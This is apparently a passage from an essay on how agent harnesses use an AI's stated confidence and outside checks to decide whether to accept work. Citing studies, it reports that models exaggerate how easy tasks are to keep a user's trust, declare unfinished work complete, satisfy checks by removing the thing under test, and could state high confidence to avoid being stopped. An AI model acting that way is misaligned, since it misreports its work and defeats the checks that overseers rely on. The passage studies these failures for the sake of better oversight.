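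Two results from the game make the inference more plausible. First, the model exaggerated more when the researchers raised the weight of the first round's fee from 45% to 65%. In situations where the user would have kept trusting it after a failure, the share of hard tasks that it reported as easy rose from 58% to 75%. Second, with the payments unchanged, that share ranged from 56% to 86% across five prompts that differed in how fully they explained the game and what they asked the model to work out.

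An agent can respond only to consequences that it knows or guesses. A harness could therefore ask for an estimate without revealing how it will be used, which takes almost no effort. But this would not help if the model had learned during training that low confidence leads to interruptions.

Another approach is to set rules under which truthful reporting is a participant's best strategy. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points to such rules, called mechanisms, but they work only under stated assumptions. Arghal and colleagues note that some guarantees of truthful reporting fail when the report affects a decision in which the forecaster has a stake. The team is in this situation if the agent prefers to have its repairs accepted.

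### Checking the result instead

Agents often declare unfinished work complete, so the most direct response is to check the work and ignore the claim. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that does this by counting a step as done only when it passes a separate check that the agent can't edit.

Such checks can also be badly wrong. When the researchers examined their own catalogue of checks, which had already passed review, they found 47 that an agent could satisfy by removing the thing under test. After they repaired these, the checks caught all 209 pieces of deliberately damaged work. But when they introduced new kinds of damage, 23.3% of the damaged work passed, so checks that catch every error their designers thought of may still miss many others.

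Writing checks by hand takes time, and models make errors when they write them. *Veritas* (2026) compared agent-written verifiers for 33 command-line tasks. With every ordinary harness, the verifiers rejected more than half of the known correct solutions. If a person has to review each rejection, such a check may save very little work.

A separate verifier can instead check the finished run. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested this on simulated retail customer service, using the same model as agent and verifier. The verifier saw at most the last eight messages and had no access to the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), and added less than one cent to the cost of each run. It reduced the share of all runs that were wrong but accepted from 57% to 21%.

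That is a large improvement, but at least 38% of the runs accepted with the verifier were still wrong. The one-cent cost also excludes the time spent handling the 99 rejected runs, 43% of the total. The verifier acts only after the run, and a rejection doesn't reverse a refund the agent has already paid or an order it has cancelled, so the verifier can't replace a judgment made before such actions.

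Other model verifiers have been more lenient. Over 1,083 runs in *TeamBench* (2026) in which they gave a verdict, they accepted 49.4% of incomplete work and rejected only 6.6% of valid work.

A change of harness can mislead a verifier as well as the agent. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) varied only the formatter, the software that turns a tool's output into text for the model. In three groups of cases, the verifiers accepted a false answer 90 times out of 90 when the formatter's wording was misleading and never when it was clear. In a fourth group, about where information came from, the wording made little difference. In a further test on 46 such false answers, the verifiers rejected all of them only when they were given the missing facts and also asked whether the answer was correct, rather than whether the output supported it. A check is therefore safer if it inspects the files or the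 database directly instead of the text the agent saw.

For the team in the opening example, a verifier as good as the one in the retail test would reject about 18 of the 30 failures and 12 of the 70 good repairs. That leaves about 12 failures among 70 accepted repairs, or 17%. The team would have to review the 30 rejected repairs, and the accepted failures would count as the equivalent of 60 more reviews. The total of about 90 is less than the 100 needed to review everything, but well above the 50 under the old harness.

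### Measuring the threshold again

The team could also keep its rule and measure how often repairs accepted at "above 80%" fail in the new harness. This takes outcomes from the new harness, because corrections fitted in one harness may not work in another. For a single threshold, that failure rate is enough, and the team doesn't need to recalibrate the whole scale.

Suppose people check 50 accepted repairs after an update and suspend the rule if 10 or more have failed. If the failure rate is still 10%, this causes a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 30%, the check detects the rise 96% of the time. But it would miss a rise to 15% about 79% of the time.

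The team needs 50 reviews for each harness it tests, which is too many to repeat for every release when popular harnesses have more than two releases a day. It could run the test after major changes to tools, permissions or prompts, and otherwise review a small random sample of accepted repairs. The sample must include repairs with very high confidence, because nobody would otherwise look at them. Fifty runs are far too few to assess rare harm, since 50 runs without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of about 6%.

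### Low confidence as a reason to stop

A more cautious rule is to use the agent's confidence to block repairs but never to approve them. The team would merge a repair only if it passes an outside check and the agent's confidence is above the threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a similar result for adding a model's judgment to a fixed check. If both must accept the work, the combination can't let through more bad work than the fixed check alone, however poor the model's judgment. The same reasoning applies to adding a condition on stated confidence, because it can only remove runs from the accepted set. But if it removes mostly good runs, failures can make up a larger share of those accepted, even though their number can't rise.

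This protection disappears if the team relaxes the check for confident agents, for example by skipping the tests when the agent states 99% confidence. It also doesn't cover actions that do their damage before the check runs. Models often take actions that they would rate as dangerous if asked about them in the abstract, so an irreversible deletion needs an approval step or a backup even if the agent puts the risk close to zero.

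A stricter confidence threshold can make an agent hand over work it could have done alone. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a controller that hands over decisions when its confidence is too low. With a threshold of 0.5, the controller made 251 decisions itself (69% of the total), and 250 of them were valid. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced its share to 44%, a loss of more than a third of its independent decisions, although only one had been invalid. A stricter threshold might be more useful on harder tasks, but a team can find out only by counting errors at each threshold.

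A rule that stops the agent when it states low confidence also gives it a reason to avoid low numbers, if it has any preference for finishing the task. An agent that always states 95% will never trigger the rule. The team would then rely entirely on the outside check, so that check has to be good enough to use on its own.
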